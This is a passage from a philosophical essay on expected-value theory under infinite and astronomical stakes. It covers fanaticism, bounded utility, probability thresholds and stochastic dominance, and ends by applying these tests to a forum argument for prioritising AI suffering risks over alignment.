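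The extension that Wilkinson favours cuts off outcomes by probability rather than by size. It leaves out the best and the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, takes the expected value of the rest, and repeats this with smaller and smaller percentages. If the results approach a limit, that limit is the option's invariant value. A relative version applies the same method to the differences between two options' outcomes, matched by rank, and it ranks the two options in all five pairs.

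| Choice | Weak expectation | Relative expectation by rank | Principal value | Relative invariant value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cereals | No verdict | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Saving a child | No verdict | Better | Better if the tails are equal | Better |
| Campaigning | No verdict | Better | Better if it changes which tail is heavier | Better |
| Reducing extinction risk | No verdict | No verdict | Equal if the tails are equal | Depends on which tail is heavier |
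| Several effects | No verdict | No verdict | A verdict in some cases | Depends on the effects |

### What the stronger extension assumes

Invariant values depend on adding up in a particular order, starting from the median and moving towards the best and worst outcomes at the same speed. Wilkinson defends this order because it is the only one that always gives the intuitive value to a symmetric gamble, such as zero for the ordinary Aquila game. This will not persuade someone who doubts that two infinite tails can cancel out, but if they reject the order, they need another way to show that the two cereals are equally good.

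A more serious problem is that the theory violates the axiom of independence. Under this axiom, if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option. The theory ranks a guaranteed outcome of zero one unit above an Aquila game with one unit subtracted from every result. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether people get the option they chose or a third game, which has a good tail as heavy as the Aquila game's and no bad tail. The theory then ranks the Aquila game infinitely higher.

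The reversal happens because choosing the Aquila game doubles the chance of every very large good outcome. With a tail exponent of ½, doubling the chance makes the outcome at any given high rank four times as good. The game's bad outcomes are only as large as the good ones were before, so the net gain is 4 − 1 = 3, compared with 1 for choosing the guaranteed zero. Any realistic view of the future mixes many models, so the ranking of two projects could change because of a possibility that neither affects.

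In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) defends the theory despite this, by proving that any theory that keeps independence must give up another very plausible condition. The proof shows that the alternatives have drawbacks too, but not that people should accept this theory.

The extended theory also implies that if the far future is skewed towards good outcomes, any increase in the chance of reaching it is better than any finite benefit today. An increase of one in a trillion would be better than saving everyone now alive. If the future is skewed towards bad outcomes, the same increase would be worse than any finite loss. Wilkinson thinks good outcomes are more likely, while the Center for Reducing Suffering expects humanity to cause more suffering than it prevents. A slight change of opinion about which way the future is skewed would be enough to switch from one conclusion to the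 other.

Giving extreme outcomes less weight avoids all this, and Wilkinson discusses that option but does not endorse it. In the Aquila game, taking the square root of each value raises the tail exponent only from ½ to 1, which is not enough for a finite expectation. Taking the cube root raises it to 1.5, which is enough. But under the cube-root rule, a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 person-years of agony counts as less bad than a certain 8, since a tenth of the cube root of 1,000 is 1 and the cube root of 8 is 2. People who worry about the worst outcomes will probably find this unacceptable.

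### Ord's infinite values

Another approach is to use a number system in which infinite totals can differ in size. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities and follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Each hyperreal can be represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this sequence represents an infinite number called ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω, which is twice as large.

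To value a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, Ord goes through the whole numbers in order and adds up what each contributes to the expected value. Each prize adds 1 and every other number adds nothing, so the total up to n is log₂(n), rounded down. The value of the game is therefore log₂(ω), rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A half chance of playing is worth half as much as playing, whereas standard theory gives both the same infinite value. Ord's method also gives the Cauchy distribution a mean of zero.

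The same method gives the Skewed Aquila game a value of about 2(c₁ − c₂)√ω, where c₁ and c₂ are the constants for the good and bad tails. If c₁ is larger, a project that raises the chance of this future by two in a million is worth twice as much as one that raises it by one in a million, but both are better than any finite benefit. Ord's numbers therefore allow comparisons between long-term projects, but they do not reduce the priority of those projects over everything else.

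Ord's theory conflicts with the continuity axiom of standard theory. According to this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. Let A be an eternity in heaven worth ω, B a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, and C nothing. On Ord's theory, every ordinary positive chance of heaven is better than the ticket. Ord suggests giving up the axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities. A 1/ω chance of heaven would be worth only 1, so the ticket would be better. The standard proof that consistent choosers maximise expected utility assumes continuity, so anyone who gives up the axiom also loses that argument for expected values.

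The result also still depends on the order of addition. Adding up the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω instead of log₂(ω). Some sums have no definite value. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either ω/2 + ½ or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. If the good and bad futures kept overtaking each other in this way as they grew larger, we could not use the theory to tell whether the future as a whole was good or bad.

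The theory also makes a St. Petersburg ticket worth more than any prize it could pay. Someone who gave up a guaranteed outcome worth log₂(ω) for the ticket would be certain to regret it. But if the ticket had a finite value, a version of the game that stopped after enough tosses would be worth more than the full game. Ord thinks we should probably accept the certain regret, though he admits it is a drawback.

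### Must anyone believe in unlimited futures?

Wilkinson's argument needs more than a positive probability for futures of every size. Suppose someone thinks each tenfold increase in the size of the future makes it a hundred times less likely. They rule out no size, but the tail exponent is 2, so the expected value exists. Wilkinson accepts the same reply to the quick argument about the Pasadena game. The case for undefined expected value therefore depends on giving some probability to a model with heavy tails, such as the one with clusters.

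That model assumes that the chances of dying out and of founding new clusters never change. The physics behind it also makes endless growth harder to believe, because the accelerating expansion that protects clusters from each other eventually stops them from reaching new places to settle. Growth could still continue if people created "baby universes", possibly through black holes, and Wilkinson cites physicists who treat this as an open possibility. He replies that any probability of endless growth above zero is enough, because multiplying the tail by a billionth does not change how fast it falls.

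This reply is strong against anyone who claims to know that growth must stop, but Wilkinson's exclusion of infinite totals weakens it. If clusters founded new ones more often than they died out, for ever, life would have a positive chance of never ending. So anyone who gives infinite totals no probability must also give such permanent growth no probability, and it is then unclear why they should still believe in rates that stay almost exactly balanced for ever. Anyone who does allow permanent growth needs a theory of infinite values as well as an extension of expected value theory for finite ones.

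The definition of t also makes it hard to say what any project would achieve. If we can predict almost nothing specific after t from our evidence, we have little reason to think that today's political reforms will still make lives better then, unless their effects are part of a trend that continues. Reducing extinction risk avoids this difficulty, because we can have evidence about survival until t. But whether survival is good or bad overall still depends on the skew of the future after t, for which our evidence is weakest.

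### A hard physical limit

A person who is certain that the future cannot exceed some finite size can use expected values again, but the largest possible futures still dominate the result. Suppose the chance that the far future contains more than x person-years, good or bad, is x^(−½) below the limit, and the remaining probability is assigned to the limit. Suppose also that a future of any size has a 51 per cent chance of being good and a 49 per cent chance of being bad. With a limit of 10^30 person-years, the expected value is a net 4 × 10^13 or so good person-years, and futures within a factor of 100 of the limit contribute 95 per cent of both the expected good and the expected bad.

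Raising the limit to 10^52 increases the expected value to 4 × 10^24, and raising it to 10^100 increases it to 4 × 10^48, but the expected value is still finite. If a project raises the chance of reaching the far future by one in a trillion, its expected benefit is 40 person-years with a limit of 10^30 and 4 trillion with a limit of 10^52. With the lower limit, an ordinary health programme could easily do more good.

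Good and bad futures may also have different limits. If good futures can reach 10^30 person-years and bad ones 10^32, the expected value becomes about −9 × 10^15, even though good futures are still slightly more likely. Swapping the limits makes it positive again. Someone who uses a physical limit to defend a long-term project therefore has to estimate how much happiness and how much suffering the same resources could produce.

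## Choosing a decision rule when a tiny probability dominates

Expected harm can be finite and still come almost entirely from one very unlikely outcome. Suppose someone has worked through the earlier checks and still finds a one-in-ten-billion chance of 10^30 person-years of extreme suffering. The expected harm is 10^20 person-years, far more than any ordinary disaster could cause. They then have to decide whether to accept a large, certain harm to remove that small chance.

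People often make small sacrifices of this kind. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a woman with a cough who misses her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. The cough is very probably an allergy, so she will probably disappoint her mother for nothing. But there is a small chance it is COVID-19, and infecting her grandfather would be much worse than missing a party.

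Negative fanaticism, as Russell defines it, is the thesis that for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is so large that it is better to suffer x for certain than to face a chance p of y. Positive fanaticism is the same thesis about benefits. It holds that for any finite good x and any p above zero, some finite good y is so large that a chance p of y is better than x for certain. A person could accept one thesis without the other, for instance by believing that happiness has a limit but suffering does not.

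Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on value is a fanatic in this sense, and so are many others. Suppose someone measures the badness of torture by the square root of its length. A one in ten billion chance of more than 10^20 years of torture is then worse than one year for certain. To avoid fanaticism, a person has to put a limit on how bad outcomes can be, or give very small probabilities less than their proportional weight.

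### A chain from one year of torture

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Kosonen retells their story of a person with one year to live in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. The devil offers ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the day.

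The same reasoning applies to harms. Almost everyone would say that a 99 per cent chance of 10^10 years of torture, with a 1 per cent chance of none, is worse than one certain year. Each further step cuts the probability of torture by 1 per cent of its current value and multiplies the duration by 10^10.

| Steps | Probability | Years of torture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10^10 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 10^20 |
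| 100 | 0.37 | 10^1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10^10,000 |
| 2,292 | just under 10^(−10) | 10^22,920 |

If every gamble is worse than the one before it, the last is worse than the first, so a person should choose a certain year of torture over a gamble that will almost certainly harm nobody. The chain can also start from something much worse, such as a million years of agony for everyone on Earth. After the same 2,292 steps, the person should choose that certain agony over a one in ten billion chance of something even worse.

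Beckstead and Thomas describe three unattractive ways to respond. One is to be reckless, which means accepting the conclusion no matter how good the thing one gives up or how small the chance one gets in return.

A timid person thinks at least one step in the chain does not make things worse. At that step, they must hold that no increase in severity, however large, can make up for a 1 per cent cut in the probability. They would have to hold the same about some step even if each cut were only a millionth of a per cent.

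One can also agree that each step is worse but deny that the last gamble is worse than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Someone with this view would pay a small fee to move back from each gamble to the one before it, until they reached the certain year. They would then pay to swap the certain year for the last gamble, and end up where they started with less money. If they had to choose from the whole chain at once, they would think each option worse than some other option. Few philosophers accept this view, so most of the debate is between recklessness and timidity.

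### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that recklessness, or fanaticism, is the least bad response. Most people reject it by intuition, but Wilkinson cites experiments in which intuition failed at much larger probabilities. Many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1 per cent chance as zero, their intuitions about a chance of one in ten billion are unreliable. This weakens the case against fanaticism but gives no reason to accept it.

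One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism concerns scale. Suppose someone would accept a year of torture for certain to avoid a one in ten billion chance of ten trillion years of it. If both durations become a thousand times longer, the choice has the same structure, so it seems the answer should stay the same. Wilkinson shows that anyone who denies fanaticism must either let the answer change with scale or be extremely sensitive to probability. In the second case, they must accept that for some pair of almost equal probabilities, no amount of torture at the lower probability is worse than a pinprick at the higher one.

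Wilkinson's main argument is that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect. If badness depends on the total suffering in history and additional suffering counts for less and less, someone might have to find out how much the ancient Egyptians suffered before deciding about a risk today. A person can rule this out by adopting background independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount to every possible outcome never changes which option is better.

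But even someone who accepts background independence can be affected by uncertainty about remote events. Kosonen gives a simple case involving a distant planet, which the following version adapts to harms. You can accept one certain year of torture or take a 1 per cent risk of 101 years. You also believe that there will be no torture on the planet if your risk turns out badly, and otherwise anything from 1 to 100 years, with each number equally likely. Adding the planet's torture to yours gives these probabilities:

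| Total years of torture | If you accept the certain year | If you take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The two options differ only in that taking the risk moves 0.01 per cent of the probability from 1 year to 101 years, so taking the risk is worse overall. If the planet is irrelevant to your choice, the risk must also be worse when considered alone. If the planet has ten billion possible totals instead of 100, the same argument shows that a one in ten billion chance of 10,000,000,001 years is worse than one certain year. The argument works for any probability above zero, so a person who rejects negative fanaticism must sometimes treat the planet as relevant to their choice.

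In this example, what happens on the planet is linked to the result of the gamble. Wilkinson's version needs no such link, but the uncertainty about remote events must have very heavy tails. Wilkinson imagines uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose they could discover exactly how much people suffered there. Until they do, someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts background independence must consider the risky option worse than the safe one, even though they know that any answer would lead them to consider it no worse. Wilkinson thinks it is more absurd to hold a judgement that any discovery would overturn than to be a fanatic.

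### The same principles with infinitely many outcomes

Russell replies that fanatics break these principles too, once a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. In W, a harmful St. Petersburg game, the possible outcomes are 2 years of torture, 4 years, 8 years and so on. Two other games, X and Y, use the same coin tosses as W plus one extra toss. If the extra toss lands heads, X causes one year of torture and Y causes twice as much as W, minus one year. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results.

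X and Y each have a one-half chance of causing 1 year of torture, a quarter chance of causing 3, an eighth chance of causing 7 and so on. Both are clearly less bad than W. If distant events are irrelevant, playing X here and Y on a distant planet must be less bad than playing W in both places. But one of X and Y always causes 1 year of torture and the other causes 1 year less than twice W's amount, so together they always cause as much torture as playing W in both places. The principle that distant events are irrelevant therefore can't hold for every gamble if only the total amount of torture matters.

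Fanatics also make judgements that any discovery would overturn. Suppose a person who measures badness in years must face either W or a harsher game, played with a separate coin, that adds one year to every result of W. The harsher game is obviously worse, so this person would choose W. But W has an infinite expected harm, so they would rather suffer any finite number of years than play W. Every result of the harsher game is finite, so whichever result they learned it had produced, they would prefer that result to W. Wilkinson's Indus Valley objection therefore applies to fanatics as well.

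Kosonen shows how someone could exploit this. Suppose a fanatic holds a St. Petersburg ticket that pays in happy lives, with one life added to every prize. After learning their prize, they will be able to pay $100 to exchange it for an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket, and they know they will want to. Since the exchange would leave them with a worse ticket and $100 less, they pay $50 now to prevent it, even though they could have kept the original ticket for free by declining every offer.

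Tarsney points out that gambles with infinite expected utility violate the continuity axiom and an infinite version of the independence axiom. This matters because philosophers often defend unlimited utilities by appealing to the axioms of expected utility theory. According to Kosonen, the standard sets of axioms typically require utilities to have limits. A defender of unlimited utilities can respond by accepting only the finite versions of the axioms, and Tarsney notes that Zachary Goodsell has constructed a consistent theory that does this.

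Russell doubts that there is a good reason for this retreat. If distant events are irrelevant because nobody can affect them, they are irrelevant whether a gamble has ten possible outcomes or infinitely many. Still, the chain from one year of torture has only finitely many steps, and each gamble in it has two outcomes. Russell's results remove much of the theoretical appeal of fanaticism, but they do not show which step of the chain is wrong.

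### Putting a floor under disvalue

One rule that avoids fanaticism is to maximise expected utility on a scale with a limit. For example, let the utility of s years of suffering be

u(s) = −Bs/(s + B)

with B = 10^12 years. When s is much smaller than B, u(s) is very close to −s, so ordinary harms count in proportion to their length. As s grows, u(s) approaches −10^12 but never passes it. A harm of 10^15 years has a utility of about −9.990 × 10^11, and one of 2 × 10^15 years has a utility of about −9.995 × 10^11. The additional 10^15 years count as only about 5 × 10^8, or a two-thousandth as much as the first 10^15.

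On this scale, the certain year at the start of the chain has a utility of −1. The expected utility is −9.8 × 10^9 after one step, −9.80 × 10^11 after two and −9.70 × 10^11 after three, so the third step makes the gamble slightly less bad. The utility of 10^20 years is already so close to the floor that increasing the harm to 10^30 years does not offset a 1 per cent cut in its probability.

However, the gamble after 2,292 steps still has an expected utility of about −99. A person with this scale would choose the certain year of torture to avoid it, just as a fanatic would. They would prefer the gamble only after 2,750 steps, when its probability falls below 10^(−12). Kosonen notes that a very distant limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical, and here the value of B determines where those choices stop.

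The scale also reverses its ranking of two options when both harms grow by the same factor, which troubles Wilkinson. A one in ten billion chance of 10^13 years has an expected utility of −91, so one certain year is better. If both harms become a thousand times longer, the chance has an expected utility of about −100 and the certain harm about −1,000, so the chance is better. A defender can say that this follows from having a limit. That is consistent, but it requires believing that the millionth victim of an atrocity matters less than the first.

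Past suffering is a more awkward problem for a utility function with a floor. Suppose someone must choose between one certain year of torture and a 10^(−13) chance of 10^30 years. If there has been no suffering before, the chance has an expected utility of −0.1, compared with about −1 for the certain year, so they take the chance. Now suppose they learn that animals suffered for 10^15 years before humans existed. One more year then counts about a millionth as much as before, but the distance to the floor is still a thousandth of what it was. The chance is now about a hundred times worse than the certain year, so they should choose the year, even though their choice cannot affect those animals.

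One reply is to give each part of the universe its own limit and add up the results. Russell shows that this makes remote events irrelevant, but the location of the victims then matters. If the limit for each galaxy is B = 10^12, 10^15 years of torture in one galaxy count as 0.999 × 10^12. The same amount split equally between two galaxies counts as 1.996 × 10^12, nearly twice as bad, although nobody suffers more.

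Another reply is to limit only the value of happiness. Russell considers a scale on which n happy lives have a utility of −2^(−n), which rises towards zero as n grows. Background independence holds on this scale, because adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same factor. But if miserable lives count as negative values of n, their disvalue doubles with each additional life. A one-in-ten-billion chance of 40 miserable lives is then about a hundred times worse than one miserable life for certain, which is an extreme form of negative fanaticism. Russell proves that background independence and several other modest principles imply positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both, so limiting one side of the scale does not solve the problem.

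Tarsney adds that a limit does little to prevent fanaticism when the disaster is already likely. Suppose the future will contain either 1,000 or 10^15 years of torture. One project would spare 1,000 years in either case, and another would lower the probability of the worse future by one in ten billion. On the scale with B = 10^12, lowering the probability is worth about 100. Sparing 1,000 years is worth about 1,000 in the milder future but only about 0.001 in the worse one. If both futures are equally likely, sparing the 1,000 years is worth about 500 and is the better project. But if the worse future has a 95 per cent probability, sparing them is worth only about 50, so a person who follows this rule should choose the one-in-ten-billion reduction.

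### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. With Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, the chain breaks at step 917, where the gamble's probability of torture first falls below the threshold.

Nicholas Smith defends this kind of rule by arguing that people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any usable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning would allow a margin around the threshold itself, then another around the higher threshold that results, and so on until people could ignore everything. Bradley Monton argues instead that people live only once, and so have too few chances for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson answers that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people. But even if ten billion people each took an independent one in 10^20 chance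 every day for a century, the probability that at least one would succeed would be only about one in 270,000.

As with the shuffled pack of cards, dividing a risk more finely can change which choice is right under a fixed threshold. Suppose a machine has a one in 5,000 chance of trapping a person in agony for 10^12 years, and destroying it would certainly cause someone else one year of agony. The probability is above Buffon's threshold and the expected harm is 2 × 10^8 years, so the owner should destroy the machine. An engineer then explains that the failure could start in any of four circuits, each with a one in 20,000 chance. If the owner counts these as four outcomes, each falls below the threshold and the owner should keep the machine, even though the total danger is the same.

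Tail discounting avoids this by lining up the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring, for example, the worst 0.01 per cent and the best 0.01 per cent. The four failures are equally bad, so they are next to each other and cover 0.02 per cent of the line, however finely the engineer divides them. Half of that remains after the cut, so the expected harm is about 10^8 years and the owner should still destroy the machine.

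However, tail discounting affects only outcomes at the ends of the line. If the agony has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a project would lower that chance by one in ten billion, the project still counts as worth the full 100 years. Tarsney thinks most real choices, including voting and efforts to prevent extinction, are like this, so tail discounting gives no reason to ignore them.

Tarsney describes a rule called quantile discounting, which ignores small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. It orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options at each position. An option ranks higher if it is better at nearly all positions and worse at only a tiny share of them, however much worse it is there. Someone who follows this rule won't give up a sure improvement for a tiny change in the probability of disaster, but they can end up with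 circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states of the world, and every state contains 20,000 years of torture. Someone offers a trade that removes one year from every state but adds 10,001 years to one of them. To a quantile discounter with a threshold of 0.01 per cent, this seems like an improvement, so they accept it, and then accept the same trade for each of the other states in turn. After 10,000 trades, every state has lost 10,000 years and gained 10,001, so the person faces 20,001 years of torture for certain, one year more than at the start.

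Tarsney proves that this problem affects any rule that always prefers a sure improvement to a sufficiently small change in probability. Such a rule must lead to circles of this kind, deny that a worse outcome is always possible, or sometimes fail to prefer a certain better outcome to a certain worse one. A lower threshold makes the circles longer. A person who ignores only differences in probability below 10^(−15) would need at least 10^15 steps to complete one. Exploiting that person would be impractical, but their preferences would still be inconsistent.

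Ordinary repetition causes trouble much sooner. A risk of one in 20,000 a day is below Buffon's threshold, but over a century it adds up to an 84 per cent chance of disaster. The natural reply is to judge the whole series of choices together, but then a person must decide which choices belong to it, including whether to count similar choices by other people. Including more choices can push almost any risk above the threshold.

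### Stochastic dominance and an uncertain world

The third alternative relies on stochastic dominance, the rule from the previous section that compares two options' chances of reaching each level of value. Nearly every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option, one that does worse in this comparison. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so people may choose any option that no other option dominates.

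On its own, this rule seems far too permissive. It lets someone choose a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand, because the first option is more likely to save at least one person. Tarsney's main result is that the rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value of the world and are uncertain what that total is.

To see why, consider a gamble with an equal chance of saving two lives and causing one death. Success lifts the total value of the world to a given level if the rest of the world falls short of it by no more than two lives. Failure drags the total below that level if the rest of the world would have reached it with less than one life to spare. Success and failure are equally likely, but success makes the difference over a range twice as wide. If the uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread smoothly enough,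 the gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching any given level, so it dominates doing nothing. For this gamble, the uncertainty is smooth enough if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within any range of three lives.

Tarsney tests the result with modest uncertainty, assuming a 95 per cent chance that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of the central estimate. Each gamble in the table has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death, and the other columns show how likely the gain must be.

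| Possible gain | Expected value favours the gamble above | Stochastic dominance requires it above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules almost agree on the ordinary gamble. For the long shot, the gamble has the higher expected value once the probability of the gain exceeds 0.025 per cent, but dominance doesn't require taking it until the probability is twelve times higher, at 0.30 per cent. Between those thresholds, dominance permits either choice.

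The gap is far larger when the possible gain is astronomical. Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and the other, a long shot, has a tiny chance of making 10^52 future lives possible. Tarsney calculates that the long shot is compulsory only if its chance is greater than roughly one divided by the width of the uncertainty about the rest of the world. This width is the length of the shortest range that has a 50 per cent probability. With a cautious width of a billion lives, the threshold is about 10^(−9). A chance well above that makes the long shot compulsory, but a chance of 10^(−30) leaves it optional, even though its expected gain is 10^22 lives.

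The same calculation applies to harms. Suppose the uncertainty about suffering elsewhere follows the type of curve that Tarsney uses, with a density that falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10^12 years away from the centre. People must then accept a year of torture for sure to avoid a vastly longer torture if the probability of the longer torture is above about 10^(−12). Below that threshold, either choice is permitted. In the last gamble in the chain, the probability is just under 10^(−10), which is above the threshold, so they must choose the sure year.

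How much freedom the rule leaves therefore depends on how uncertain people should be about the universe. Nobody knows how large the universe is, and under one prior that Tarsney takes from cosmology, the chance that its volume exceeds V falls only in proportion to V^(−2/3). Our uncertainty could span far more than a billion lives. If it spanned 10^40 lives, the threshold would drop to about 10^(−40), and the rule would require most of the gambles it was supposed to leave optional. Tarsney would treat such a result as a discovery about what we ought to do rather than an objection to the rule, because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than any intuition about tiny probabilities.

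The main drawback is that the rule makes choices depend on remote events, as Wilkinson warned. A person who learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains would be permitted to refuse a gamble that the rule had required the day before. Tarsney's defender can reply that stochastic dominance imposes the same requirement on everyone who accepts it, including people who also maximise a bounded utility function. This is a good reply to timid people who hoped to avoid the problem, but fanatics do not need it because they would take the gamble in either case.

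Russell also calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because the rule does not make the fanatical choice wrong below the threshold. Tarsney later defends a middle position in which rationality neither requires nor forbids fanatical choices. To avoid a cycle of trades, a person would treat each choice as a commitment and refuse any later trade that conflicts with it. In the example with 10,000 states, they could accept the first 9,999 trades but would have to refuse the last one.

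### The same sacrifice under each rule

The table shows when, under each rule, someone should accept one certain year of torture to reduce the chance of 10^30 years of it. It assumes that B is 10^12 years, that tail discounting ignores 0.01 per cent of the probability at each end, and that uncertainty about the rest of the world follows the curve used above for harms.

| Rule | Removing a chance of 10^(−10) | Removing a chance of 10^(−13) | Lowering a 50% chance by 10^(−10) |
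|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a limit | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Bounded utility | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Tail discounting | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Stochastic dominance | Accept | Either | Accept |

All four rules support the sacrifice in the last column, although it changes the probability of disaster by no more than the sacrifice in the first column does. Anyone using one of these rules against an argument from astronomical stakes therefore has to show that the disaster itself is improbable, not just that one project can do very little to prevent it.

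The verdicts in the middle column also depend on numbers that nobody has measured. If B were 10^14 instead of 10^12, a person with a bounded utility would accept the year of torture to remove a chance of 10^(−13). Anyone who adopts such a rule should therefore fix the limit or threshold before seeing which projects it favours, and apply it equally to risks they would rather ignore and risks they already take seriously.

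## Applying the tests to the argument from AI hell

The forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts the chance of an s-risk at 0.1 to 10 per cent between now and shortly after superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) arrives. The argument from AI hell therefore does not start from a tiny probability. The post concludes that preventing s-risks from AI deserves priority over alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

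The estimate starts from a 90 per cent chance of a "multipolar takeoff", in which several AI systems become very powerful at about the same time. The writer guesses that an s-risk is 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that, which gives 0.9 to 9 per cent. The 90 per cent is based on the gradual progress between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), which made a sudden leap by one system seem less likely. The 1 to 10 per cent assumes that a single failure to cooperate could start a war between AIs, and that one hostile system with a hundredth of the others' power might cause it. These are rough guesses, but even a probability of one in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold.

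The writer also thinks that only about a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment, and that s-risks are easier to prevent, just as it is easier at a shooting range to avoid hitting the person next to you than to hit the centre of the target. Most of the work would be finding ways for AIs to avoid destructive conflict, which nearly every AI should want. These would be modelled on escrow, where a third party holds the payment so that two people who distrust each other can trade.

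### An exchange rate of 300 million to one

The case for putting s-risks first depends even more on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. The writer would accept one second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss. Ten years contain about 300 million seconds, so by this ratio a year of extreme suffering cancels out about 300 million years of extreme bliss. The writer calls the ratio "highly unstable" because it changes with the imagined scenario, and adds that a smaller ratio might be enough.

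Suppose a hell and a paradise would have the same population and last equally long, but the hell counts as 300 million times as bad as the paradise is good. Lowering the chance of the hell by one in 300 million is then worth as much as raising the chance of the paradise from zero to certainty. Whether the hell has a probability of 0.1 or 10 per cent makes little difference to which goal comes first, because those probabilities differ by a factor of 100, while the exchange rate between hell and paradise could be anything from one to 300 million or more.

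The rate can also reverse the ranking of two lotteries. The first gives a 98 per cent chance of a valley of joy that lasts billions of years and a 2 per cent chance of a valley of suffering that lasts just as long. The second gives a 1 per cent chance of each valley, and otherwise an ordinary future whose value is negligible in comparison. If suffering and joy count equally, the first is worth 0.96 valleys of joy and the second is worth nothing. At 300 million to one, they are worth about minus 6 million and minus 3 million, so the second is better, as it is at any rate above 97 to one.

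People may not be able to infer the right rate from their own reactions. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure because a crippling injury harmed our ancestors more than any single pleasure could help them. Future minds might not share that imbalance, and people today can hardly imagine the happiness those minds might be capable of.

The trade of a second for ten years also takes place within one life, with the sufferer's consent. In an AI hell, the victims would not have consented, and other people would enjoy the bliss. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers it especially wrong to expose someone to extreme suffering for another person's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that relieves nothing bad. Driving fast enough to endanger pedestrians may be right if it saves a passenger from chronic pain, but not if it only makes the passenger's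 pleasure more intense. This is a good reason not to let some people's bliss make up for others' agony, but it doesn't support any particular exchange rate.

Someone unsure of the rate can't settle the matter by averaging, because the result depends on which unit they use. Suppose they are 99 per cent confident that the rate is one to one and 1 per cent confident that it is 300 million to one. If they use a year of bliss as their unit, a year of suffering is on average as bad as about 3 million years of bliss are good. If they use a year of suffering, a year of bliss is on average as good as 0.99 years of suffering are bad.

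Some moral views avoid the problem by making the exchange rate infinite. DiGiovanni describes views on which no amount of happiness can justify a net increase in certain forms of suffering. Classical utilitarians, by contrast, may put a flourishing future first if s-risks are improbable enough.

### When the act pays

The exchange rate drops out if the cost and the benefit are both measured in extreme suffering. Suppose an act costs one person-year of such suffering for certain and removes a millionth of the probability of a hell of L person-years. If that probability is p, the act prevents

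p × L/1,000,000

person-years on average, and it pays when this is more than one. With p at 1 per cent for every L, the average is L/10^8, so the act pays once L exceeds 10^8. That is about five days of agony for everyone now alive, so any astronomical hell easily qualifies.

If the probability falls with size L as 0.01 × L^(−a), the average becomes L^(1−a)/10^8. If a is below 1, the act is worthwhile when L exceeds 10^(8/(1−a)).

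| Probability of a hell of L person-years | The act pays when L exceeds | Probability of a hell of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at every L | 10^8 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 × L^(−0.5) | 10^16 | 10^(−10) |
| 0.01 × L^(−0.9) | 10^80 | 10^(−74) |
| 0.01 × L^(−1.1) | Never | – |

With an exponent of 1.1, a larger hell makes the act less worthwhile. The act prevents about a third of a second of suffering on average when L is one person-year, and less when L is larger.

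With an exponent of 0.9, the act can be worthwhile, but only if the hell is so large that it may be physically impossible. If each of Bostrom's 10^52 lives lasted a century, they would total 10^54 person-years. For a hell of that size, the act would prevent an average of 22 hours of suffering in exchange for a year. Yudkowsky's rough figure of 10^80 centuries for all the galaxies within reach is just large enough to make the act worthwhile.

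The last column also shows whether the argument relies on tiny probabilities. At a constant 1 per cent, someone can accept the act without giving weight to tiny probabilities of disaster. In the rows for 0.5 and 0.9, the act becomes worthwhile only when the hell is extremely improbable, so accepting it also requires a decision rule that gives weight to such improbable hells. With the bounded utility scale used earlier, which has its floor at 10^12 years, the act is still worthwhile in the first row but in none of the others.

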